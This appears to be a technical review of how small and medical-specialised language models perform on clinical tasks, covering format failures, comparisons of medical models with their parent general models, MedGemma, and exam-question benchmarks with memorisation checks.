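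Rounding the parameters to 4 bits had a small effect on most models. But for Llama 3.1 8B, rewording a DiagnosisQA question changed whether the answer was right on 20 percent of questions after rounding, up from 12 percent before. Its MedQA figure did not change. A hospital should test the rounded version it plans to use, because the developer's results for the full version may not apply.

Commercial models have the problem too. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested questions about medical images and found that rewording them changed 19.3 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers and 22.8 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The test used the 500 questions on which models had changed their answers most often, so the rates for ordinary questions would be lower.

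### Turning clinical notes into data

Hospitals often need more than a multiple-choice answer. A program that fills in a medication list needs the drugs and doses in a format it can read, and one missing quotation mark can make the whole output useless. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) tested seven general models of 3B to 14B on just over 100 notes from MIMIC. It tested three common data formats, JSON, XML and YAML, without constrained decoding.

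Each model received an open request for all the data in a note and targeted requests for medications, symptoms or demographic details. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a standard program could not read.

| Model | JSON, open | JSON, targeted | XML, open | XML, targeted | YAML, open | YAML, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 1.6 | 55.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.9 | 0.6 | 57.0 | 2.8 | 52.3 | 2.5 |
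| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2 | 2.2 | 45.8 | 3.1 | 76.6 | 7.8 |
| Mistral 8B | 18.7 | 4.0 | 42.1 | 10.9 | 52.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.7 | 2.8 | 60.7 | 5.6 | 71.0 | 13.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 16.8 | 0.6 | 57.0 | 5.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.2 | 5.6 | 58.9 | 18.4 | 70.1 | 24.9 |
| Average | 15.5 | 2.3 | 51.4 | 6.8 | 60.7 | 12.5 |

The format and the request affected the failure rate more than model size did. Across all formats and requests, the 14B models failed 9.7 percent of the time, the 8B models 17.4 percent and the 3B to 4B models 19.1 percent. Asking for one kind of information in JSON brought every model's failure rate below 6 percent. A hospital can change the format and the request in a few minutes without new hardware.

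Longer notes caused more failures, but the effect was modest. Neveditsin and colleagues' estimate, which adjusts for the type of note, implies that 1,000 extra words cut the odds of a readable output by a little more than half. If 10 percent of outputs failed on short notes, about 20 percent would fail on notes 1,000 words longer. Physicians' notes caused more failures than their length alone would predict, probably because they are full of compressed measurements. Discharge summaries were the longest notes, but their regular headings and lists made them easier to convert than other notes of the same length.

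Many JSON errors were trivial, such as a blood pressure of 128/68 without quotation marks, and constrained decoding would prevent them. In other failures, a model repeated "Hepatic dysfunction" until it reached the output limit. Constrained decoding would not reliably stop this because each new list entry is valid, so the constraints would also have to limit the list's length. The study measured only whether software could read the outputs, so Phi-4's perfect JSON may still have contained the wrong drugs.

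### The failures that remain

Broad instruction tuning mostly stops a model from continuing the text instead of answering. The four tuned general models in Hariprasad's study gave usable answers at least 89 percent of the time, even with a limit of 10 tokens. But a developer's statement that a medical model has had such tuning doesn't guarantee that it will follow instructions. *ClinFusion* (2026) introduced a test of how well models follow medical instructions, on which the instruction-tuned MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 27.4 out of 100 because it consistently failed to answer in the prescribed formats. ClinFusion-8B, a medical model from the team that designed the test, scored 98.1, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 scored 96.0. The team had an obvious advantage on its own test, but the result shows that an 8B medical model can learn to follow a format.

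A larger model does not always keep to the required output format. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) tested how well models extract data from research papers. When working on single papers, a 9B version of Qwen broke the format in 65 percent of its outputs and a 122B version in 42 percent, while Gemma 4 31B never did. The most common error was a wrong label at the top of the output, which constrained decoding would prevent. When the models had to combine several papers, they more often returned a correctly labelled but empty list. Constrained decoding could also require at least one entry, but a model forced to name a side effect might invent one.

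Neither remedy ensures that a model carries out every part of a request, puts the right value in each field or gives the same answer when a colleague describes the patient differently. In long conversations, the model must also remember earlier instructions. *MedMT-Bench* (2026) tested this in medical conversations with distracting information and ambiguous or mistaken requests, and every model, including the most advanced, scored below 60 percent. For now, a small model is easier to control when a program sends it one short request at a time and repeats the instructions that still apply.

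## Medical models compared with the general models they were made from

Several medical models have failed at clinical work that general models could do, but medical training may not be the cause. A medical model may also be older than the general model or come from a weaker parent model. The cleanest test is to compare each medical model with its own parent. Two large studies did this and found that medical training seldom helped models work with clinical text and often made them worse at it. Most of the models in those studies date from 2023 and 2024, and Google's newer MedGemma compares better with its parent.

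### Finding the right parent

Comparing a medical model with a stronger general model than the one it was made from can make its medical training look far more harmful than it was. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) compared BioMistral 7B, which was made from version 0.1 of Mistral 7B Instruct, with the much stronger version 0.2. BioMistral correctly answered 27.9 percent of case questions from the medical journal JAMA, and Mistral version 0.2 answered 52.1 percent.

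*Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* (Dada, Koraş and colleagues, 2024) tested all three models on LongHealth, a set of questions about long patient records. BioMistral scored 26.7, the model it was actually made from scored 30.0, and version 0.2 scored 57.4. About nine tenths of the gap between BioMistral and version 0.2 therefore came from improvements to Mistral between the two versions.

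### Separate prompts and a test for chance

The prompt can also determine which model scores higher. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) compared ten medical models of 7B to 70B parameters with the general models they were made from, and chose a prompt for each model separately. They tried 110 prompts per model, combining 11 layouts with 10 sets of worked examples, and kept the one that scored best on a separate set of questions.

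Whether Clinical Camel 70B beat its parent, Llama 2 70B, depended on the prompts. When both models had the prompt that suited Clinical Camel best, Clinical Camel won on six of eleven sets of knowledge questions and lost on none. When each model had its own best prompt, Clinical Camel won on none and lost on four. On one of these sets, the two best prompts differed mainly in their worked examples and in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

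Some differences are also just luck. The difference in accuracy between a medical model and its parent is

(questions only the medical model got right − questions only the parent got right) / all questions.

To estimate how much this difference could vary by chance, Jeong and colleagues drew a new set of the same size from the test questions, allowing repeats, and recalculated it. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of models and took the middle 95 percent of the results. If that range included zero, they called the comparison a tie.

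Suppose a test has 105 questions. The medical model correctly answers 12 that its parent gets wrong, and the parent correctly answers 8 that the medical model gets wrong. The medical model is ahead by 3.8 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +12 points, so the result counts as a tie.

These two precautions lowered the medical models' win rate in zero-shot comparisons on knowledge questions from 74.2 percent to 9.0 percent. The higher figure comes from using one prompt, chosen to suit the medical model, and no test for statistical significance. Jeong and colleagues found that none of the models' developers had tested for significance, and that some had not compared their model with the general model it was made from.

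### Ten medical models and their parents

The knowledge questions came from examinations and research abstracts, and the note questions came from eight sets of real clinical text. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the medical models won, tied and lost.

| Questions | Method | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Zero-shot | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge | Three worked examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
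| Medical knowledge | After fine-tuning | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0.0 |
| Clinical notes | Zero-shot | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes | Three worked examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Clinical notes | After fine-tuning | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

The 56.7 percent loss rate is the study's most quoted result, but it comes from only 30 comparisons (ten models on three sets of questions). All three sets used snippets of text. In one, the model had to identify whether one sentence from a note implied or contradicted another. In the other two, it had to identify what an abbreviation meant, such as whether "RA" stood for "room air" or "rheumatoid arthritis".

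The team left longer notes out of this test because just one of them nearly filled most of the models' context windows, leaving no room for examples. Even the zero-shot test used only notes of up to 3,000 tokens, so the study does not cover long records.

Small size does not explain why medical models lost to the general models they were made from. When given three examples, the five 7B or 8B medical models won 5 of their 15 comparisons and lost 9, while the five 70B medical models won 3 and lost 8.

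Many of the losses seem to have occurred because the medical models didn't answer in a usable format. With constrained decoding, which enforces the format, their loss rate on zero-shot knowledge questions fell from 34.8 to 14.6 percent. On clinical notes with three examples, they lost 13 comparisons and won 10. A hospital that enforces the answer format would lose much less by choosing one of these medical models, but it would have little reason to choose one over the general model it was made from.

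The best zero-shot results on notes may also overstate the benefit of medical training. Clinical Camel beat its parent model on seven of the eight sets, and the first version of Med42 70B, another medical model, did so on six. Both were made from the version of Llama 2 without instruction tuning, and their medical training included conversations, so they may simply have learned to answer questions. With three examples in the prompt, which also show an untuned model how to answer, Clinical Camel won on none of the three sets. Med42 still won on two, so its medical training may have helped.

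### When the hospital trains the model itself

A hospital with labelled notes can fine-tune either a medical model or its general counterpart, and the choice then hardly matters. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned each pair on the same examples, training a small number of added parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. On knowledge questions, the medical models were never significantly worse and were 1.6 percentage points more accurate on average. On clinical notes, 68 of 75 comparisons showed no significant difference. The medical model was better in five and worse in two, but chance alone would produce about four significant differences in 75 comparisons, so these results are not evidence of a benefit.

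One set had only 105 test questions, too few to reveal a small difference, so a tie there does not prove that the models are equally good. But the two abbreviation sets had more than 3,000 test questions each, and the models performed almost equally well on them too. General models also did well after training on small sets, the smallest with 319 examples. A hospital could collect that many, and would probably gain more from doing so than from looking for a medical model to train.

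### Longer records and six clinical tasks

Dada and colleagues covered the longer texts that Jeong and colleagues had to leave out. In the October 2025 version of their paper, they tested twelve medical models on six tasks. Three used short texts: comparing pairs of sentences, condensing patients' questions, and listing a patient's problems. The other three used longer texts: answering patients' questions about their discharge summaries, assigning diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, and LongHealth. They tested the two models made from Llama 2 only on the short-text tasks because those models' context windows were too small for the others.

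Eleven of the twelve medical models scored lower than their parent models on at least one task, but this count is a poor measure of whether medical training made them worse. If the training had no effect and scores moved up or down by chance, a model would still score lower on at least one of six tasks about 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁶). The study used the same prompts for every model and did not test for significance, so the small differences it found mean little.

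Seven of the medical models were made from Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. In 37 of 42 comparisons, the medical model scored lower than the general model it was made from. On the three tasks with long texts, it scored lower in 20 of 21 comparisons, and the one gain was a tenth of a point.

LongHealth accounts for many of the largest losses. It consists of 400 multiple-choice questions about 20 invented patients, whose records average about 5,500 words. In the first part, the model answers questions about the patient's documents. The second part adds irrelevant documents. In the third, the documents do not contain the answer, and the model has to report this instead of choosing an answer. The overall score is the average of the scores on the three parts.

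| Parent | Parent's score | Medical model | Medical model's score | Change when the answer is absent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30.0 | BioMistral 7B | 26.7 | +4.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30.0 | BioMistral-7B-DARE | 30.5 | +1.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30.0 | Internist.ai 7B | 44.2 | +45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.8 | Med42-8B | 57.8 | −12.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.8 | Aloe-8B-Alpha | 49.7 | −22.6 |
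| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | Meditron3-8B | 50.5 | −52.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.8 | OpenBioLLM-70B | 72.9 | −28.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.8 | Med42-70B | 56.4 | −79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.7 | Meditron3-70B | 67.7 | −54.6 |

Most of the drops came from questions whose answer was not in the record, as the last column shows. Meditron3-8B scored 20 points less than Llama 3.1 8B overall, and these questions accounted for more than 17 of those points. On each of the other two parts, Meditron3-8B lost only about four points and Med42-70B lost less than two. These models could still find facts in a long record nearly as well as the general models they were made from, but they were much worse at reporting that a fact was missing.

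This fault is dangerous in a hospital. If a nurse asks how a patient reacted to penicillin and the record never mentions the drug, a model that always answers may invent an allergy or rule one out.

The gap between Meditron3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B may partly reflect Meta's instruction tuning, because Dada and colleagues, like the Lausanne team, used the tuned version of Llama. Meditron3-8B would still be the worse choice for a hospital, because the hospital could download either version of Llama for free.

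### Invented diagnosis codes

The coding task required models to list the diagnoses in 500 discharge summaries as codes from the International Classification of Diseases, which has more than 70,000. Dada and colleagues measured the share of listed codes that exist in the classification. This share was 49 percentage points lower for Meditron3-8B than for Llama 3.1 8B. Compared with Llama 3 8B, it was 17 points lower for Aloe-8B-Alpha and 7 points lower for Med42-8B.

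Some medical models had begun to list codes in numerical order. In one published example, Med42-8B listed the codes from S02.0 to S02.9, which cover skull and face fractures, four times. Its parent model gave only four codes, though two came from an older edition of the catalogue. Aloe-8B-Alpha gave two other codes and then counted from I25.41 to I25.78, a range of heart disease codes that includes many that do not exist. Llama 3 8B sometimes counted too, but its published lists were shorter.

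A program can reject invented codes by comparing each one with the official catalogue, but someone would still have to read the letter to check whether a real code fits the patient.

### How new training can erase old skills

The usual explanation for these losses is catastrophic forgetting. A language model uses the same parameters to recall a drug's side effects, keep to a format and stop at the end of a list. Medical training adjusts those parameters to reduce error on medical text, which can weaken skills that the medical text does not use.

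Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in general training examples. The model then learns to minimise a combined error,

total error = r × error on general text + (1 − r) × error on medical text,

where r is the weight given to general text. With r at zero, the model can lose a general skill without any penalty.

MedGemma is good evidence that medical models can lose some general ability. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) says Google made the 27B text version by following the final training stages of Gemma 3 with medical text added. Even so, accuracy on MMLU Pro, a test of 12,032 questions from many subjects, fell from 67.5 percent for Gemma 3 to 60.2 percent for MedGemma. For the 4B models, it fell from 43.6 to 39.1 percent. A seven-point drop on so many questions is substantial, though Google calls the decreases on general tests minor. That description is fair for a second test,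 of general knowledge in many languages, on which neither size changed by more than a point.

The older models' failures also fit the explanation. They mostly kept their ability to read long records but lost the ability to report that an answer was missing or to end a list, two skills that developers usually teach through general instruction tuning. Dada and colleagues also saw models repeat the same words endlessly and ignore instructions, especially with long inputs. Medical training also lowered instruction-following scores in four of the MeditronFO team's six models.

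Dorfner and colleagues offer further, weaker evidence. They noticed a smaller decline in medical models that had only been fine-tuned on examples, as one would expect if longer training on medical text overwrites more of what the general model learned. But OpenBioLLM-8B, one of those fine-tuned models, answered only 17.9 percent of the JAMA questions correctly, against 57.1 percent for Llama 3 8B.

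The failures on missing answers may come from the examination questions used in training rather than from forgetting. These questions always have a correct option, so a model trained on thousands of them may learn that every question has an answer. If so, adding general examples would be an indirect remedy, and developers could instead add medical questions whose answer is missing from the text. None of these studies compared the two remedies.

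### Merging a medical model with its parent

BioMistral-7B-DARE was the only medical model in the study by Dada and colleagues that beat its parent on all six tasks. Its developers made it by weight merging, which combines the parameters of two models without further training. This is possible when both models have the same structure, as a medical model and its parent do.

DARE stands for "drop and rescale". A program first subtracts each of the parent's parameters from the corresponding parameter in the medical model, which gives the change that medical training made. It then cancels a randomly chosen fraction p of the changes and enlarges the others to compensate:

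merged parameter = parent's parameter + change / (1 − p), or just the parent's parameter if the program cancelled the change.

Suppose a parameter was 0.500 in the parent model and 0.510 after medical training. If the program cancels half of all changes and doubles the rest, this parameter either returns to 0.500 or becomes 0.520. Across millions of parameters, the average change stays the same, but half of the parameters return to their original values. The remaining changes are meant to preserve the effects of medical training and interfere less with older skills.

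The merged model scored higher than BioMistral on five of the six tasks. It recovered what BioMistral had lost on LongHealth, which supports the idea that the original training had damaged useful settings. Its gains over the parent model were mostly small, such as half a point on LongHealth and 0.2 points on patients' questions. The largest gain was 7.4 points on coding, where more of the codes it produced were real.

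One successful merge is weak evidence that merging works in general. Version 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, a general model, also beat BioMistral-7B-DARE on all six tasks, so waiting for the next general model would have raised scores more than medical training and merging did together.

### Internist.ai and the advantage of a weak parent

Internist.ai 7B gained even more on some tasks. Its developers combined continued pretraining with fine-tuning and emphasised high-quality data from mixed fields. On LongHealth, it scored 44.2 against 30.0 for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. The whole gain came from questions whose answers were not in the record, where it scored 45.6 points higher, while its average on the other two parts was slightly lower. Medical training therefore does not always make a model worse at reporting missing information.

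Internist.ai also gained 11.5 points on comparing sentences and 8.0 on coding, but it scored lower on all three tasks that required free text. When condensing patients' questions, it scored 15.2, compared with 31.1 for the tuned Mistral 7B. The comparison is not quite fair to either model, because Dada and colleagues used the tuned Mistral 7B, while Internist.ai was made from the untuned version. Its gains could be due to better instruction tuning or better medical data.

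In this study, the medical models that improved on the general models they were made from mostly came from weak general models. The three made from Mistral 7B v0.1 scored higher than Mistral in 12 of 18 comparisons, while those made from Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 beat their general models in 5 of 42. Jeong and colleagues saw a similar trend after fine-tuning on knowledge questions, where the medical models made from Llama 3 beat their general models less often than most of those made from Llama 2.

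They suggest that general models may already have been trained on much of the medical text. Most of the medical models they tested were trained on PubMed articles, and common training sets for general models also include PubMed. Training on the same text again can add little, but it can still impair other skills.

### MedGemma and Gemma 3

MedGemma is stronger evidence that medical training can help, because Gemma 3, the general model it was made from, was already strong. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on medical tests and found that MedGemma did better than Gemma 3 at both sizes. It calculated a win rate for each model from its results against the others on 19 tests with checkable answers. MedGemma 4B had a win rate of 0.378, compared with 0.321 for Gemma 3 4B. For the 27B versions, the rates were 0.502 for MedGemma and 0.461 for Gemma 3.

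Part of the disagreement with the older studies may come from the grading. Warner and colleagues noticed that small models and medical models more often did not follow the requested answer format, so their grading program accepted the option's letter, its full text or both. This is a sensible way to measure a model's knowledge, but hospital software that expects a single letter would accept fewer of these answers.

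In Google's own tests, MedGemma also scored higher than Gemma 3, both on examinations and on other tasks. One of these tests was AgentClinic, in which a model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. On 200 cases based on hospital records, MedGemma 27B was right 46.0 percent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 35.2 percent. This is the best evidence of a clinical benefit, because Google had not trained MedGemma on data from these cases. On another 215 cases, based on examination questions, MedGemma led by 5.5 points, which could be chance. Neither model's 4B version could follow AgentClinic's instructions well enough, so medical training did not cause that failure.

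The benefit was smaller when the model only had to read a record. Google asked both models 4,377 questions about the invented records of 19 patients, which contained coded entries but no clinical notes. MedGemma 27B answered 86.3 percent correctly and Gemma 3 27B 84.2 percent. Training MedGemma on similar questions about other patients raised its score to 93.6 percent, a much larger gain than the original medical training had brought. Gemma 3 might have done just as well with the same training, but Google reports no score for that. Given the same questions about the Finnish breast cancer records, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.6 points higher than MedGemma.

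Google made both MedGemma and its parent model, Gemma 3, so it could reuse Gemma 3's original data and training procedure. Most other developers of medical models can't do this. A university team that starts from Meta's Llama, for example, doesn't have the original data or procedure, so it has to guess which general examples will preserve Llama's existing skills.

A medical model that outperforms the general model it was made from may still do worse than another general model of the same size. In the comparison by Warner and colleagues, a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B had a win rate of 0.483, well above MedGemma 4B's and not far below MedGemma 27B's. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3 4B that also reads images is better than MedGemma 1.5 at text questions about medical knowledge, but worse with medical images. In *MILM* (2026), a study of predictions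 from irregularly timed measurements, Qwen3 4B did better than the original MedGemma 4B on all eight accuracy scores. Software could read all of Qwen3's answers, but a large share of MedGemma's were unusable.

The same problem affects larger medical models. Baichuan-M2 32B, a medical reasoning model, beat its parent, Qwen2.5 32B, which is not a reasoning model. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general reasoning model, roughly matched Baichuan-M2 on tests with checkable answers. Baichuan-M2 was still better on open-ended tasks, with a win rate of 0.476 compared with 0.413 for Qwen3, so its medical training may have improved its written answers.

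### Rating conversations about melanoma

Shared decision-making means that doctor and patient weigh the treatment options together. Researchers measure it with OPTION12, a form on which an observer rates twelve aspects of a consultation on a five-point scale. Rating takes a lot of time, and observers often disagree.

Wit, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the practice of shared-decision making (OPTION12)*, tested whether small models could measure shared decision-making from transcripts of Dutch consultations about melanoma, a skin cancer. An earlier abstract from the project, *Measuring the practice and implementation of shared-decision making (OPTION12)*, lists three general models, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and two medical models, Meditron and Medllama. All three general models did better than the two medical ones, which hallucinated and did not follow the instructions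 properly.

Gemma 3 12B agreed best with the human ratings, but the correlation was a moderate 0.51, which means its ratings account for about a quarter of the variation in the human ones. The models had trouble tracking the order of events and who had said what, and finding passages that supported a rating. Wit and colleagues conclude that such models cannot replace human raters but could assist them.

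The results are still unsettled. The earlier abstract reported a correlation of 0.83 for Gemma 3 in a pilot with 11 consultations, and Mistral 7B matched the human ratings on more items than Gemma 3, despite a lower correlation. The study is also weak evidence about medical training, because neither medical model was made from Gemma 3. Adding MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B would show whether medical training helps or hurts in this task.

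## Smaller and larger models compared on medical examination questions

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on the same 3,076 medical examination questions. The larger models scored 8.7 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 13.4 points on one set of questions and only 1.3 on PubMedQA, the set whose prompts include the evidence.

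### Six pairs of models

The questions came from MedQA (1,273), MedMCQA (1,000), PubMedQA (500) and MedBullets (303). MedBullets is a newer collection of patient cases for doctors preparing for the later stages of the US licensing examination. Every model received the same instructions through online services in September 2026. The gaps below are in percentage points and come from unrounded scores.

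| Smaller model | Larger model | MedQA, smaller (%) | MedQA, larger (%) | MedQA gap | MedBullets gap | PubMedQA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5.6 Luna (size undisclosed) | 85.3 | 94.7 | 9.4 | 16.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (284B) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1,600B) | 94.0 | 94.4 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.7 Plus (size undisclosed) | 91.9 | 94.7 | 2.8 | 10.6 | 0.8 |
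| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | 67.5 | 89.9 | 22.4 | 21.8 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 8B | Mistral Large 3 (675B) | 77.4 | 88.8 | 11.4 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | 85.6 | 92.0 | 6.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |

"Smaller" here means smaller than the other model in the pair. DeepSeek V4 Flash would take up about 142 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, so few hospitals could run it. Without the DeepSeek pair, the average gap on MedQA rises from 8.8 to 10.5 points. Google's larger model counts as small under the 30B cutoff, yet it beat Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 on MedQA, which have about 15 and 25 times as many parameters. When the twelve models are divided at 30B instead, the six small models average 83.3 percent on MedQA and the six large ones average 92.7 percent.

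In some pairs, the models also differ in age. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B nine months before Llama 4 Maverick, and OpenAI released GPT-OSS 20B eleven months before GPT-5.6 Luna, so the larger models probably benefited from newer training methods. Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested GPT-OSS 120B, which came out in the same month as the 20B version. Across all four question sets, it led the 20B version by 6.1 points, compared with Luna's lead of 10.9. In two other pairs that include a small model, both models came out together, and the gaps were 6.6 points for MedGemma and 10.4 for Mistral. Six to ten points is therefore a fairer estimate of the effect of size, though it rests on only three pairs. Even with all six pairs, the average lead just misses statistical significance after the study's strictest correction for running many tests.

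### Small models and the GPT-4 of 2023

GPT-4 answered 86.1 percent of MedQA questions correctly in 2023, and the study reports a score of 87 percent for human experts. Qwen 3.5 9B, which fits on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card, now scores 91.9 percent. This result is the best evidence in the study that a model does not need to be enormous to score well on medical examinations.

Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode to reach that score, and the prompt and answer together averaged about 5,700 tokens per question, compared with 1,600 for GPT-5.6 Luna. With answers that long, a doctor might wait a long time for each one if the model ran on an old hospital graphics card. The model did less well on MedBullets, where it scored 77.2 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

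MedGemma 4B scored 85.6 percent, close to GPT-4, but that figure needs checking. The *MedGemma Technical Report* gives the same model 64.4 percent, and even the small version of MedGemma 2 scores only 82.3. On PubMedQA, the study's result and Google's differ by little more than a point. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran both MedGemma models through another company's service, which may have used different settings or even a different model. Longer written reasoning could also explain part of the gap between 64.4 and 85.6 percent. Until someone runs the downloaded 4B model on the same questions, a hospital should plan with Google's lower figure.

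The same doubt applies to the size comparison. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, MedGemma 27B scores 85.3 percent on MedQA, almost 21 points more than the original 4B version, but the paired study found a gap of 6.4 points.

The choice among small models affects scores more than moving from a smaller model to a larger one does on average. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 24.4 points higher on MedQA than Llama 3.1 8B, which has almost as many parameters. Llama's age explains some of this gap, but Ministral 8B, released only three months before Qwen, also scored 14.5 points lower than Qwen. A hospital that replaced Llama with Qwen would gain more than twice as many points as the average gain from moving to a larger model, without buying any hardware.

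### The cost of a correct answer

Nananukul and Kejriwal also divided what they paid for each model by the number of questions it answered correctly:

cost per 1,000 correct answers = 1,000 × total cost / correct answers.

GPT-5.6 Luna cost $8.89 and gave 2,703 correct answers, or $3.29 per thousand correct answers. On the same measure, Llama 3.1 8B cost $0.08, GPT-OSS 20B cost $0.20, and Qwen 3.5 9B, which produced long reasoning, cost $1.09. MedGemma 27B was the most expensive at $7.69, but that reflects the price of the service that ran it. A hospital with its own server would have quite different costs.

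The calculation leaves out the cost of wrong answers. For every thousand correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B gave about 530 wrong ones and Luna about 140. Paying a clinician to find Llama's 390 extra mistakes would cost far more than the $3.21 saved.

Taking the majority answer of the six smaller models did not help either. It was correct on 85.1 percent of all questions, compared with 86.8 percent for the best of the six alone, DeepSeek V4 Flash, because the weaker models outvoted it too often.

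### Without the answer choices

Because doctors rarely get four possible answers to choose from, Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the choices from the 2,576 questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets and had the twelve models write their own answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the official one. The models' average score fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent.

| Model | With choices (%) | Without choices (%) | Drop (points) | Tokens per question with choices | Tokens per question without |
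|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8 | 65.9 | 23.9 | 1,620 | 490 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1 | 48.5 | 37.6 | 1,620 | 180 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3 | 46.5 | 36.8 | 5,730 | 530 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 1,810 | 210 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4 | 49.9 | 27.4 | 1,890 | 900 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6 | 41.2 | 31.3 | 1,870 | 420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 1,690 | 390 |

The token counts include the prompts, and those with choices also cover PubMedQA.

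Blind guessing explains little of the fall. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among four choices on the rest. Its score is then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4.

A model that could answer 76.4 percent of the questions without guessing, and guessed the rest at random from four options, would score 82.3 percent. Guessing would therefore account for about 6 of the 31 points lost when the options were removed. Models can also use the options to rule out implausible choices or recognise an answer that they would not have produced alone. A clinician's question would not give the model this help, so the part of the fall that comes from losing it is relevant to clinical use.

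Another part comes from questions that make little sense without their answer choices. One MedMCQA question asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing. The official answer is CRISPR, and a model that named another real gene-editing tool would probably have lost the point. The grading seems sound. An independent expert, a veterinarian, reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline.

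The two MedGemma models lost the most, and Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes a model rely more on the choices. Shorter answers could also explain the drops. The questions average 82 words, or about 110 tokens, so the 180 tokens for MedGemma 27B left room for little more than the instructions and a short answer. The three models with the largest drops were also the only three whose token counts fell by about nine tenths, and they seem to have stopped writing out most of their reasoning when the choices were removed. On MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B fell by 28.4 points, which was the average for all twelve models. Medical training may still contribute, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of the shorter answers.

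Less reasoning does not explain the whole drop, because Qwen 3.5 35B, one of the study's two extra models, lost 30.1 points even with its reasoning mode off.

The larger models averaged 87.3 percent with the answer choices and 57.6 percent without them, while the smaller models averaged 77.3 and 44.2 percent. Removing the choices widened the average gap from 10.1 to 13.4 points, and the gap grew in all six pairs. But the larger models' advantage shrank when measured by the ratio of right to wrong answers, which was about twice as high as the smaller models' with the choices and 1.7 times as high without them. The gap in points may have widened partly because scores near 100 percent have little room to differ.

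Removing the answer choices also changed which small model looked best. MedGemma 27B led GPT-OSS 20B by 8.7 points with answer choices but trailed it by more than a point without them. A hospital that wants written answers to clinical questions would benefit from testing models on that task before choosing one by examination score.

### Memorised questions

Copies of these question sets are widely available online, so the models may have been trained on them. To look for signs of this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. Claude judged whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8 percent of the questions, MedGemma 27B on 17.9 percent and Llama 3.1 8B on 9.3 percent.

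A model can reconstruct a question from its answer choices without having seen the question before. If the four choices are antidotes, for example, a question about poisoning is a good guess. Two runs of another Claude model both classified 107 of 120 successful reconstructions as ones that could have come from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither run found a reconstruction that repeated a distinctive detail of the original question.

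The models scored higher on questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with the answer choices and 14.5 without. This gap may reflect difficulty rather than memory, because easier questions are probably also easier to reconstruct. Among models given the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly.

The models were also given the first half of 180 questions and asked to write the rest. Naming the source in the prompt made the completions no closer to the original. When the prompt named the source, only 10 of 2,160 completions matched the original nearly word for word, compared with 4 when it did not.

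Every model answered more than half of all questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them, so memorised wording does not explain most of the scores. It also does not seem to explain why larger models score higher, because the questions that only the larger model of a pair answered correctly were harder for that model to reconstruct than its average question. A model could still have memorised the medical fact behind a question from some other page, but that is stored knowledge rather than memorised wording.

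### Recalling facts and reading supplied text

The gap of 1.3 points on PubMedQA suggests that size helps a model recall facts more than it helps the model read. PubMedQA alone can't establish this, because models' scores on it barely differ. GPT-4 scored 81.2 percent in 2023, and the best of the fourteen models scored 81.6. All twelve models in the pairs missed the same 42 of its 500 questions, some of which depend on whether a cautious finding counts as "yes" or "maybe".

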